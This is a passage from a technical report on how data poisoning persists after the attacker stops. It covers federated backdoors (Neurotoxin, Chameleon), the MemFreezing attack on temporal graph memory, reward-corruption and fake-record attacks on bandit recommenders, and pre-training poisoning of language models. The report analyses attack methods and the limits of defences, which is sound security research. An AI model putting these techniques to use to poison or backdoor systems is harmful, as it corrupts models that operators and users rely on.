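Operators can speed up the decay by adding random noise to the model in every round. In one Reddit test, weak noise cut the lifespan of the plain backdoor from 17 rounds to 13 and that of Neurotoxin from 70 to 41. Neurotoxin lost proportionally more, probably because honest updates barely change the weights it uses, whereas they already disturb the plain backdoor's weights. Weak noise also reduced Chameleon's lifespan from 661 rounds to 150. But in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, noise and size limits strict enough to stop the attack also made the model much less accurate.

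With a defence called SparseFed, the server applies only the largest changes in each round, which makes it harder to hide a backdoor in weights that honest devices rarely change. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this weakened Neurotoxin but didn't stop it.

Other defences try to keep the poison out, and they can also make whatever gets through fade sooner. Krum cut Chameleon's lifespan to 72 rounds, and FLAME cut it to 102. Krum also stops the attack by Wen and colleagues. However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack easier, because their attacker submitted a model very close to the current one, which Krum was then likely to select as the next shared model.

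Such defences also have drawbacks. Taking the median of the updates reduced a word predictor's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even when there was no attack. Krum and similar rules need to compare individual updates, which many federated systems encrypt so that the server can read only their sum. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that no defence against federated backdoors has remained effective over time, especially against attackers who adapt to it.

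Waiting for a backdoor to fade works only if the attacker stays away. In the word-prediction system that Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied, an attacker who controlled 8 of about 83,000 devices achieved an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server selected 100 devices per round, so it would have picked one of those eight about once during that period. A backdoor that takes more than 100 rounds to fade would, on average, still be working when the server next picked one of the attacker's devices.

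## Temporal graph networks: attacks on stored node memory

An attacker can corrupt a temporal graph network after training has ended by altering the memory vector that summarises each node's history, whereas backdoors in federated models are stored in the weights.

Much of this research uses a dataset of Wikipedia edits, in which each edit adds an edge between two nodes, a user and a page. The network may have to predict which page a user will edit next (edge prediction) or whether the site will ban the user.

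### How node memory works

When a user edits a page, the network creates a message for the user's node and another for the page's. In TGN, a widely used model, each message contains both nodes' current memories, the time since the receiving node's last update and any features of the edit (Lee, Lee and Shin, *Spear and Shield*, 2023). The network then combines the message with the receiving node's old memory to produce the new memory. To make a prediction about a node, TGN combines its memory with those of its neighbours.

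Training sets the weights that control all of these steps. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a node's memory changes only when the node takes part in an event. If a user makes no edits for a month, that user's poisoned memory stays the same all month. Noise decay therefore depends on the number of events at a node, not on calendar time or rounds of training.

Dai and colleagues describe their attack, MemFreezing, as evasion when they discuss one defence against it. It counts as poisoning in this report because it changes what the model stores.

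### How a gated memory forgets

TGN updates a memory with a gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides how much of the old memory to keep:

s(t) = (1 − z) · n + z · s(t−1)

Here s is the memory, n is a candidate for the new memory, which the unit computes mainly from the incoming message, and z is a gate between 0 and 1. Each number in the memory has its own gate. If z stayed constant, a share zᵏ of the old memory would remain after k updates, just as (1 − η)ᵏ of a fake sale remains in the kettle counter. But the unit recalculates z at every update from the message and the old memory.

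An attacker could therefore look for a memory that pushes its own gates close to 1, so that later messages barely change it. Dai and colleagues searched for the best such memory in a TGN trained on the Wikipedia data. Its gates averaged only 0.64, with a standard deviation of 0.12. They estimate that the gates could reach 0.96 if the node's neighbours had similar memories. The difference compounds quickly:

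| Situation | Gate z | Old memory left after 5 updates | Old memory left after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node alone, trained model | 0.64 | 11% | 1% |
| One node alone, theoretical limit | 0.88 | 53% | 28% |
| Similar neighbours, theoretical limit | 0.96 | 82% | 66% |

The 0.64 and the 0.96 aren't directly comparable, because 0.64 comes from a trained model and 0.96 from a calculation that assumes randomly distributed weights. The same kind of calculation gives 0.88 for a node alone, so the fairer comparison is between 28% and 66% retained after ten updates. Assuming constant gates is also a simplification. In the trained model, a number whose gate was one standard deviation above average would keep 6% of its old value after ten updates, rather than 1%.

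The calculation also ignores the content of the new messages. If a node's neighbours are corrupted too, their messages reintroduce some of the corruption. In the extreme case where n equals the old memory, the formula returns the old memory for any z.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a memory is a single number, 0 when clean and 1 just after an attack on a whole group of nodes. At each update, a share q of the incoming information comes from other members of the group and the rest from clean nodes, so n = q · s. The corruption then shrinks by a factor of z + (1 − z)q per update. With z = 0.64:

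| Share q from corrupt neighbours | Factor per update | Corruption left after 10 updates | Half-life in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 14% | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.928 | 47% | 9.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | never halves |

In the kettle counter, the clean and poisoned runs received the same honest counts, which cancelled out. In a temporal graph network, the inputs include the memories of other nodes, which differ between the two runs, so the gap between the runs can sustain itself. How long it lasts depends on q, and q depends on which nodes interact with the group after the attack. An attacker who can't predict those interactions can't know how fast the gap will decay.

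Dai and colleagues saw a similar effect in the real model. A memory chosen to resist messages on its own still drifted noticeably over later updates. When they gave two of a node's neighbours the same memory as the node, the memories quickly settled into a nearly constant state. These stable states were similar across nodes, so many nodes could share one.

### Aiming for an uninformative state

In the main version of MemFreezing, the attacker knows the model's weights, all events so far and the current node memories, but nothing about later events. The attacker adds fake events once, one per targeted node, and removes them after the attack, so the model receives only real events from then on.

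Earlier attacks on graph networks choose fake data that cause as many errors as possible on predictions the attacker can already see. The attacker needs to know the right answers to those predictions, and each new event makes those answers less relevant. MemFreezing is instead designed to push node memories into a stable state that carries little information about the node. The attacker doesn't have to know which page a user will edit next, because a memory that no longer responds to the user's edits will be of little use for predicting any of them. In a test without an attacker, Dai and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 30% when node memories never changed.

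The attack targets connected groups of nodes, whose members keep each other's memories stable. It also tries to spread the stable state to nodes that will interact with the group later. The attacker can't see these future neighbours, so the method substitutes slightly altered copies of the current neighbours, and blank memories for nodes that haven't joined the graph yet. The copies are a reasonable guess on the Wikipedia data, where neighbouring memories have an average cosine similarity of 0.87 (1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular).

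### What the main experiment found

Dai and colleagues tested four models (TGN, JODIE, DyRep and ROLAND) on edge prediction. They attacked 5% of the nodes once, at the start of the test data, and measured accuracy at timestamps 0, 25 and 50. On Wikipedia, 5% is about 460 nodes, so the attacker adds about 460 fake events to a graph with 157,474 edges. The comparison attacks were designed for graphs that don't change. These are the results for TGN on Wikipedia, where accuracy without an attack is 0.93:

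| Attack | Timestamp 0 | Timestamp 25 | Timestamp 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNode | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TDGIA | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Meta-Attack-Heuristic | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MemFreezing | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

FakeNode and TDGIA do more damage than MemFreezing at first, but that damage has almost disappeared by timestamp 25, even though their fake data stay in the graph. MemFreezing's effect starts small and grows after the attacker has left. By timestamp 50, it had lowered accuracy by 5 to 18 percentage points, with an average of 12, across all four models on Wikipedia and two Reddit datasets.

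The growth comes from the attack spreading between nodes. In the Wikipedia TGN, the memories of 100 targeted nodes stayed more than 0.92 similar to their state at the attack for over ten timestamps. The similarity of their direct neighbours to that state rose from 0.51 after one timestamp to 0.88 after 15, and that of the neighbours' neighbours from 0.24 to 0.84. Dai and colleagues count every node with a connection to a target as affected. By that count, attacking the nodes with the most connections affected nearly twice as many others as attacking those with the fewest, but the count measures how far the attack could have spread, not how many memories it changed.

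On a graph of Wikipedia talk pages with 1.1 million nodes, TGN's accuracy was 0.97 without an attack and 0.84 at timestamp 50 with one. The results for the Reddit-title dataset are less reliable, because all 48 accuracy figures for attacked models are identical to those for the Reddit-body dataset, although the models' clean accuracies differ. This is probably a copying error.

### What accumulated accuracy hides

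The accuracy figures are running averages. Accumulated accuracy at timestamp 50 is the share of correct predictions among all those made since the attack. Because this average responds slowly, it can understate how much a model has recovered or worsened.

If each timestamp has the same number of predictions, simple arithmetic recovers the approximate accuracy in each period. For TGN on Wikipedia, this gives:

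| Attack | Timestamp 0 | Timestamps 1–25 | Timestamps 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeNode, 5% of nodes | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MemFreezing, 5% of nodes | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| MemFreezing, 1% of nodes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift the last column by about 0.015 either way. Even so, the larger MemFreezing attack did more late damage than one would expect from its accumulated accuracy of 0.75. The smaller attack did less late damage than expected, as the model had recovered most of its accuracy by timestamp 50, even though its accumulated accuracy was still only 0.85.

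This recovery isn't typical. In the same calculation for TGN on Reddit, accuracy was still about 0.85 in the second period under an attack on 1% of the nodes, compared with 0.97 without an attack. But the recovery does show that the state isn't always self-sustaining. An attack's lifespan can't be calculated from the published figures, because that would require its success at each timestamp.

Accuracy under FakeNode was 0.96 in the last period, higher than the clean accuracy of 0.93. The attack presumably didn't improve the model, so the later predictions may have been easier. The main results give only one clean figure for each model and dataset, so small differences at a particular timestamp are hard to interpret.

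### Immediate damage against persistence

MemFreezing lasts longer partly because it gives up some immediate damage. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding a second goal of causing as many errors as possible right after the attack. The combined attack did more harm to the first batch of predictions, but its effect then dropped sharply. The targeted memories became less stable and less similar to later neighbours.

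The two goals conflict because the memory that causes the most errors now is unlikely to be one that the update rule leaves unchanged. Later messages change it, and the errors disappear. In another test, Dai and colleagues dropped the requirement that memories start near their stable state. The memories still settled eventually, but not at the values the attacker had chosen. They drifted away even faster when neighbours did not support each other.

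An attacker who can attack repeatedly has less need to make this trade. Dai and colleagues also attacked 1% of the nodes at each of four different times. FakeNode and TDGIA still did less damage than MemFreezing, because their effects faded before the next attack while MemFreezing's added up.

### The cost of not knowing future neighbours

The substitute neighbours work only if later neighbours resemble present ones. Dai and colleagues tested a case where they don't by altering the Wikipedia data so that the targeted nodes later interacted with nodes whose memories were random. The attack still drew these neighbours towards the stable state, though less strongly. They attribute the remaining effect to the blank memories in the simulation, which prepare the attack for nodes unlike the present neighbours.

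They then gave the attacker random memories as substitutes. This version did better when the future was random and worse on the real data. An attacker who knew which kind of future was coming could choose the better version, so even this attack is less effective without that knowledge. The test measured the similarity of memories, not prediction accuracy, so it doesn't show how many more errors the right choice would cause.

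Timing seems to matter less. Dai and colleagues tried the attack at eight points between 10% and 80% of the way through the test data, and the effect on TGN was similar each time.

Not knowing the model is a larger handicap. In a further test, the attacker trained a substitute model on part of the original training data, designed the attack on that, and used it against the real model. These are the accumulated accuracies at timestamp 50:

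| Model the attacker used | TGN, Wikipedia | JODIE, Wikipedia | TGN, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| The real model | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Substitute trained on 80% of the data | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Substitute trained on 60% of the data | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

With the better substitute, the drop for TGN on Wikipedia is half as large as with the real model, and the drop for JODIE almost disappears. Even these results may overstate what an outside attacker could do. The substitutes' weights started out very similar to the real model's and slowly diverged during training, which suggests that both began from the same initial values, and an outsider wouldn't normally know those. Dai and colleagues also designed one attack for three models at once and tried it on various models. It lowered accuracy, but by less than an attack based on the real model.

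### Limits and defences

Unlike the other models, JODIE scales a node's memory just before a prediction by a factor that depends on the time since the last update. Dai and colleagues think this makes JODIE more resistant because the attack can't distort the elapsed time, which is useful information in itself. For example, a Wikipedia user who posts again after a long absence is less likely to face a ban.

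Time-based decay can help, but it doesn't reliably protect a model. JODIE's advantage was clearest in predicting bans, which is scored by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions). After an attack on 5% of the nodes, JODIE's score fell by only 0.03 by timestamp 50, while the other three models lost between 0.10 and 0.13. The advantage was inconsistent in edge prediction. JODIE lost 11 percentage points on Wikipedia, about as much as DyRep and ROLAND, and 14 on Reddit, where DyRep lost only 5.

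The type of memory also affects the attack. Dai and colleagues replaced TGN's gated unit with an LSTM, which keeps separate long-term and short-term memories, so the attacker has to stabilise both. Neighbours reached a similarity of only about 0.6 to the targeted state, compared with over 0.8 in the original model. Accuracy still fell by an average of 8% by timestamp 100.

Standard defences did little against MemFreezing. Two of them change the training, either by exposing the model to deliberately disturbed memories or by limiting how strongly its output can react to small input changes. With these defences, the attack still reduced accuracy by more than 10% on average by timestamp 50. Another defence ignores the half of a node's neighbours that are least similar to it. This filter raised TGN's accuracy on Wikipedia under attack only from 0.75 to 0.76. It is poorly suited to an attack that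 makes neighbours more alike, because it may keep the corrupt ones.

Lee and colleagues propose a defence, T-SHIELD, which filters out suspicious edges and discourages abrupt changes in how the model represents a node. Discouraging abrupt changes might limit the initial jump into the stable state, but it wouldn't counteract a memory that hardly changes afterwards. Dai and colleagues didn't test T-SHIELD, so this is only a guess based on its design.

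The attack leaves the weights clean, so resetting the memories is a possible defence. Dai and colleagues tested random resets and a reset every 25 timestamps. Both gave limited protection and could reduce accuracy even without an attack, because a reset also deletes legitimate history. After a random reset clears one node, neighbours that are still corrupt can corrupt it again. Resetting all memories at once should remove the attack from the stored state, but accumulated accuracy would still include every error from before the reset, so it may understate the benefit.

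An operator with a complete log has a better option in principle. The weights and the sequence of events determine the memories, so the operator could restore a copy from before the attack and reprocess only the honest events. But the operator has to know which events were fake, and this is hard to tell from the memories alone because stable memories are common. In the Wikipedia TGN, over 70% of ordinary updates leave a memory very similar to what it was before. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model could rely less on memory and more on current input when a memory looks suspicious, but they haven't built such a defence.

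### What other attackers of temporal graphs know

Dai and colleagues describe MemFreezing as the first attack to assume only limited knowledge of the future. This is wrong for machine learning in general, since Zhang and colleagues studied poisoning without future data in 2019, and later work did the same for evasion and federated learning. The claim is more plausible for temporal graph networks, because the earlier attacks that Dai and colleagues cite assume an attacker who sees the whole graph, including events after the attack.

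One of these is T-SPEAR, the attack in *Spear and Shield*. Its attacker doesn't know the victim model but sees all the data, and adds edges that a substitute model scores as unlikely. Two later attacks require less data. The attacker in *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) sees the complete training history. In *LORETTA*, Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) criticise T-SPEAR for giving the attacker the validation and test data as well as the training data, and limit their own attacker to the training data.

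| Attack | Data the attacker sees | Knowledge of the victim model | When the attack happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPEAR | The whole graph, including the test period | None, uses a substitute | Before training |
| HIA (Jeon and colleagues) | The complete training history | None, uses a substitute | Before training |
| LORETTA | The training part | None, needs no substitute | Before training |
| MemFreezing, main version | All events up to the attack | Weights and memories | After training |

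MemFreezing therefore assumes less about the future than T-SPEAR but more about the model than any of the other three. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are an upper bound because they assume access to the complete history, and a real attacker might see only part of it.

HIA and LORETTA also have to work without the test data, but they don't face noise decay in the same way. They corrupt the training data, so the damage is in the model's weights, which are not retrained on clean data during the test. However, Pal and colleagues note that earlier tampering with a changing graph quickly loses influence as new edges arrive, and that a model's memory may dilute isolated attacks.

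Their results can't be ranked against those of MemFreezing because the metrics and the amount of tampering differ. Pal and colleagues report an average drop of 29.47% and Jeon and colleagues a drop of up to 35.55%, both in mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high the correct answer comes in a list. In its main tests, LORETTA changes 30% of the edges. If that share applies to the training part of the Wikipedia data, LORETTA changes about 33,000 edges, over 70 times as many as MemFreezing adds.

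*Exploiting Temporal Importance for Adversarial Attacks on Dynamic Graphs* (Budi and Amagasa, 2026) examines whether early tampering does more damage because it has longer to spread. The study compared two models that process a graph as a series of snapshots. EvolveGCN-O updates its weights from one snapshot to the next, while GC-LSTM keeps its weights fixed and carries forward only information about the nodes. The study used two attacks that altered the training data, one of which favoured changes to early snapshots.

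On a dense network of company emails, favouring early changes made the attack on EvolveGCN-O up to 6.1 percentage points more damaging but slightly weakened the attack on GC-LSTM. Budi and Amagasa explain that early changes build up through the evolving weights but not through the node information. This fits a gated memory that forgets corruption unless something sustains it. The advantage did not appear on the other two datasets, and on a sparse Reddit graph, favouring early changes weakened the attack on both models.

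No independent replication of MemFreezing, or published reply to it, appears to exist as of October 2026. Pal and colleagues use 11 attacks for comparison and Budi and Amagasa use four, but neither set includes MemFreezing. The evidence that corrupted node memory can persist after the attack ends therefore comes from one research group, whose accuracy tables don't show how much results varied between runs.

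## Bandit learners: when the model chooses its own data

In the cases so far, clean data kept arriving whatever the model predicted. A bandit learner partly determines which data it gets, because in each round it picks one of several options and observes only that option's reward. For example, if an online shop shows a visitor only an advert for a kettle, it finds out whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether they would have clicked on an advert for a teapot. The learner therefore has to balance using the option with the best record against trying others that may be better.

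The ε-greedy rule picks a random option in a fraction ε of the rounds and the option with the highest average reward in the rest.

### Why noise decay can stall

If an attacker makes a good option look bad, the learner rarely picks that option and so rarely receives the clean data that would correct the mistake.

Suppose visitors click on the kettle advert 10% of the time and on the teapot advert 5% of the time. The shop uses ε-greedy with ε = 1% and already has an accurate estimate for the teapot. The kettle advert is new, and a rival's bots view it 50 times without clicking. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) also uses this form of click fraud as an example. The kettle's average is now 0%, so the learner shows it only when it explores. Half of those rounds go to the teapot, so the kettle advert appears about once in 200 rounds.

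After m genuine views, the kettle's expected average is 10% × m/(50 + m). Halving the bias takes 50 genuine views, or about 10,000 rounds. If the shop had shown both adverts equally often, 100 rounds would have been enough. The learner goes back to the kettle when its average overtakes the teapot's, which takes longer if the two adverts are almost equally good:

| Teapot's click rate | Genuine kettle views needed | Rounds if shown equally often | Rounds with 1% exploration | Clicks lost with 1% exploration |
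|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 8% | 200 | 400 | 40,000 | 800 |
| 9% | 450 | 900 | 90,000 | 900 |

These figures are based on expected averages, so a few lucky clicks could bring the kettle back sooner. The lost clicks are the learner's regret, which is the reward it misses by not always picking the best option.

Poison that raises an estimate fades much faster than poison that lowers one. Suppose the kettle's estimate is accurate, the teapot advert is new, and the bots click on the teapot advert 50 times. The teapot's average starts at 100%, so the learner shows it in almost every round and collects genuine data on it. With a true click rate of 5%, its average falls below 10% after about 900 rounds. The learner recovers about eleven times as fast as it did from the fake views, even though the fake clicks distort the estimate far more.

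Many learners also explore less over time, because exploration seems wasteful once the estimates are good. If the exploration rate is 1% at round 1,000 and then falls in proportion to 1/t, the learner doesn't collect the 50 genuine views until about round 22 million.

Another common rule, UCB (upper confidence bound), has no random exploration. It picks the option with the highest value of

average reward + 3σ√(ln t / N)

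where t is the round, N is the number of observations of that option, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It grows slowly while the learner ignores an option, so UCB eventually tries every option again.

But UCB can take a very long time to return to an option. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* that if an option's average is at least 3σδ₀ below that of the attacker's preferred option, plus a margin for estimation error, UCB is unlikely to pick it again before round exp(N·δ₀²). N is the number of observations of that option, including fake ones, so fake observations reduce the bonus as well as the average. For ratings of 0 or 1, σ can be set to 0.5, and a gap of 0.45 plus the margin gives δ₀ = 0.3. With 100 observations, UCB is then unlikely to pick the option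 again before about round 8,100. With 200, that rises to about round 66 million.

### Steering almost every choice

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) studies an attacker who intercepts the learner's rewards. In each round, the attacker sees which option the learner picked and the true reward, and can change that reward before the learner receives it. The attacker knows the learner's algorithm but not the options' true average rewards. The attacker aims to make the learner pick one inferior option, the target, in almost every round, while keeping the total size of the changes small.

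The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever the learner picks a rival option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep the rival's average below the target's. Because the target's average is only an estimate, the attacker keeps a safety margin between the two, which shrinks as the learner collects more data on the target.

The attacker can do this with a rule based on past rewards, without knowing future ones. Only new data on a rival could make that rival look better, and the attacker sees every such reward before the learner does. The safety margin covers the other risk, that the target's average falls as its own rewards come in. In contrast, attackers in the control problem that Zhang and colleagues studied in 2019 had to plan ahead.

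Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the attacker's total change to the rewards grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. This holds for UCB and for ε-greedy with an exploration rate that falls as 1/t. Once the rivals look inferior, these learners pick them only about log T times, and the attacker needs to alter rewards only in those rounds. Going from 10,000 rounds to 10 million increases log T by 75%. In the earlier kettle example, by contrast, a sustained attacker had to replace a twentieth of the original boost every night, so the total grew in proportion to time.

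Constant exploration would force the attacker to alter more rewards. With ε fixed at 1%, the learner would keep picking rivals at the same rate, and the attacker would have to alter their rewards each time. But the shop would have to show a random advert in 1% of rounds forever.

In one simulation, ε-greedy chose between two options whose average rewards differed by 0.1. It picked the worse one in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without an attack. In a 10-million-round simulation of UCB, the learner picked the attacker's target option in all but two rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without one. These are toy problems, and the attacker could change a reward by any amount, which would be impossible with clicks or star ratings.

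Raising the target's rewards instead would require a far larger total change to the rewards, because a successful attack makes the learner pick the target in almost every round, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, later reduced the total change needed to attack UCB to the order of √(log T) and proved the first lower bound on the total change such attacks need.

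These attacks are all sustained, unlike the 50 fake views in the shop example. The attacker rarely needs to act but has to watch every round. Jun and colleagues don't test what happens after the attacker leaves, but in their UCB simulations a large change near the start kept the target ahead for many later rounds, which suggests that recovery would be slow.

### Fake records added before launch

Few attackers can rewrite genuine feedback, but many can post reviews from fake accounts. The 2025 paper by Zeng and colleagues therefore considers an attacker who can only add records, with ratings inside the permitted range. In its simplest attack on UCB, the attacker waits until a rival has a set number of observations (154 for T = 1,000,000 and δ₀ = 0.3), then adds one batch of the lowest possible ratings for it. With high probability, UCB then does not choose that rival again until after round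 T. The attacker acts only once per rival but needs access while the learner is running.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) removes that access too. Operators often start a bandit learner with historical data. In this one-shot attack, the attacker adds fake records to that history before launch, and all later feedback is genuine. The attacker sees the honest history and knows the algorithm and the planned length T, which includes the history, but doesn't know future rewards.

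The attacker can add low ratings for the rivals and high ratings for the target. The low ratings last because UCB doesn't pick the rivals, but the high ratings lose influence because the learner picks the target in every round and receives honest feedback on it. If the target is one of the worst options, the attacker must add enough high ratings in advance to keep its average high through T rounds of honest feedback.

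If ratings range from 0 to 1 and the target's true average is close to 0, keeping its average at ρ or higher takes about Tρ high ratings. Each rival then needs about 9σ² ln T / ρ² low ratings. Raising ρ requires more high ratings and fewer low ones, and the total is smallest when two thirds of the fake records go to the target. For K options, this total grows as T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3), so making the attack last twice as long takes about 1.6 times as many fake records. If the target's true average is well above 0, the attacker hardly needs to promote it, and the total falls to the order of K log T.

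The experiments use film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, converted into likes and dislikes. The target was *Glitter*, which only 11 of 669 viewers had rated at least four stars, and its rivals were the films with the most ratings. After the attack, UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round after launch, in every repeat and at every length tested, up to a million records and rounds combined.

However, this persistence requires many fake records. With ten films and T = 1,000,000, the main term of the formula for the attack's size gives about 124,000, or an eighth of all the data. For T = 1 billion, the share falls to about 1.4%. The setting also favours the attacker, because each film had only five honest ratings at launch and the learner relied on its entire history. Zeng and colleagues suggest that giving less weight to historical data, or auditing it, might reduce the damage, but they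 didn't test this. The viewers were also simulated, with ratings drawn at random according to each film's fixed share of likes.

### What robustness costs

Research on robust bandits measures an attack by its total corruption C. This is the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward in each round, summed over all rounds, whether or not the learner picks that option. A robust learner's regret should grow slowly with C, even though the operator doesn't know C.

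Standard algorithms can fail badly by this measure. Active arm elimination, a relative of UCB, tries all options in turn and permanently drops any that look clearly worse. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds can make it drop the best option.

They solve this by running about log T copies of this algorithm side by side. Each round goes to one copy at random, and each copy receives about half as many rounds as the one before. A copy that gets one round in 1,000 receives about a thousandth of the corruption on average, so the slowest copies remain almost uncorrupted. When a slow copy drops an option, all faster copies must drop it too. The regret bound grows linearly with C, but C is multiplied by the number of options K, by logarithmic factors, and by the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior options, where Δ is an option's gap to the best one. Without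 an attack, the bound is about log T times larger than UCB's.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) reduces the part due to corruption to K·C. Its algorithm, BARBAR, works in increasingly long periods and uses only data from the previous period to decide how often to try each option. Every period includes some trials of options that look bad, so clean data about them keep arriving. In the analysis, the weight of any past corruption falls by a factor of eight with each new period, which restores the noise decay that other bandit learners can lose.

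An even simpler defence works against a one-shot attack at the start of the data. Gupta and colleagues show that a learner can run active arm elimination and restart from scratch at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The operator doesn't need to know when the attack ended, because by the time the data stream has doubled in length since then, the learner has restarted on clean data alone. The regret is then about C plus the usual amount, up to logarithmic factors. In principle, restarting would also work against fake records added before launch, but the learner would lose the honest history too.

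Later work removed the factor K in the general case. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) does this by fixing the length of each period in advance, so that an attacker can't stretch it. Its main bound is C plus a term that grows with log² T. Hu and Chen credit a 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin with a better bound, in which that term grows with log T, but the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports a bound of order log T + C for a simpler algorithm called SAMBA.

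In the worst case, every algorithm has regret at least proportional to C. If an attacker makes two options look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess, and it picks the worse one about half the time. Lykouris and colleagues also prove a lower bound when the corrupted rewards count towards the learner's results. A learner that does very well on clean data can only rarely try options that look inferior, so it goes for long periods with almost no new data about them. An attacker can make the best option look inferior just before such a period.

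These guarantees limit regret to about C, while Jun and colleagues' attacker controls almost every choice with changes totalling only log T. Both results can hold because the robust algorithms assume a weaker attacker, who must alter the rewards before knowing which option the learner will pick. In the shop example, the learner shows the kettle advert about once in 200 rounds. An attacker who sees the choice first needs to alter one reward in that time, while one who doesn't must alter the kettle's reward in all 200 rounds to be sure of changing the one the learner receives. This protection depends on the learner choosing randomly, because an attacker who knows all the data can predict what UCB will pick.

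In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) show that an attacker who acts after seeing the learner's choice can make even algorithms that assume nothing about how rewards arise pick the attacker's target in almost every round. They also prove that, to achieve this, any attack that works without knowing the learner's algorithm must change the rewards by a total amount of at least the same order as theirs.

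## Language models: poison that must survive later training

A bandit learner can stay poisoned because its own choices keep it from collecting the data that would correct it. A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). It receives billions of tokens of clean data regardless of what it writes, so early poisoning lasts only if very little of that data undoes the planted behaviour.

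### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer trains the model to predict the next token in text taken mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at following requests. Instruction tuning then trains it on example requests with good answers, and preference training teaches it which of several answers people prefer. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as coding. These later stages are together called post-training. After release, the developer may keep training the model on user feedback, and other companies may fine-tune it for their own purposes.

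Web text is the easiest of these data to poison because anyone can publish it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite an estimate that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site saves the copies that developers use. That would be about 0.27% of the pre-training data for OLMo, an open language model. Post-training data are harder to poison because developers often select and check them by hand.

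But the pre-training attacker in the same paper doesn't know the model's design, where in the training run the poison will appear, or anything about post-training. That includes the chat template, the fixed markers that developers wrap around requests and answers, so the planted behaviour has to work inside a template the attacker has never seen.

### How ordinary examples fade

Privacy researchers had already measured how long models remember harmless examples. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, count an example as forgotten once attempts to detect or extract it succeed no more often than a set rate. For speech and language models, they planted random sequences called canaries in the training data and measured

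exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the planted canary)

The rank is 1 if the model finds the planted canary more probable than every alternative. Each point of exposure lost doubles the rank.

Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech recognition model on each canary 20 times, then removed the canaries from the training data. Over the next 10,000 steps, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6, meaning the canaries became about 330 times harder to guess. Exposure took another 40,000 steps to fall to about 2. In a language model with 110 million parameters, exposure peaked at about 2 and returned to 1, the level of random guessing, within 10,000 steps.

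Repetition slowed forgetting. When an image classifier had trained on an example ten times, attempts to detect that the example had been used in training took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70% precision. When it had trained on the example only once, precision was below 70% within 200 steps. Examples also lasted longer if the classifier trained on them just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate, because later updates were much smaller.

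Someone who knew the whole training set and the order of the data could detect old examples almost perfectly. In a test on a simple image classifier, detection was still 97% accurate after 95 passes through the data. The kettle counter shows why, since anyone who knows all the honest counts can recompute both the clean and the poisoned run and tell them apart, however small the gap. That knowledge makes a trace easier to find without making it larger, so it wouldn't keep a backdoor working.

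Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked facts instead of random sequences. They resumed the pre-training of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted descriptions of invented people and places, such as a government of Mars. After each training step, they measured the probability the model assigned to the correct endings of sentences about these inventions. The probability jumped each time the model was trained on a description, then fell again.

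They describe the share R of the gain that remains with

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log(t₂/t₁)

where t₁ and t₂ are numbers of steps since the last peak and a is the decay constant. Every doubling of the elapsed time therefore costs the same number of percentage points. An invented example compares this with the exponential decay of the kettle counter, starting from the same early losses:

| Steps since the peak | Share left, logarithmic decay | Share left, exponential decay |
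|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 70% |
| 400 | 60% | 54% |
| 800 | 50% | 31% |
| 1,600 | 40% | 11% |
| 3,200 | 30% | 1% |

Chang and colleagues call the relationship a power law, but a power law never reaches zero, whereas this line does after 25,600 steps in the example. A mixture of weights that fade at very different speeds would produce roughly this curve. A similar mixture could explain some federated backdoors.

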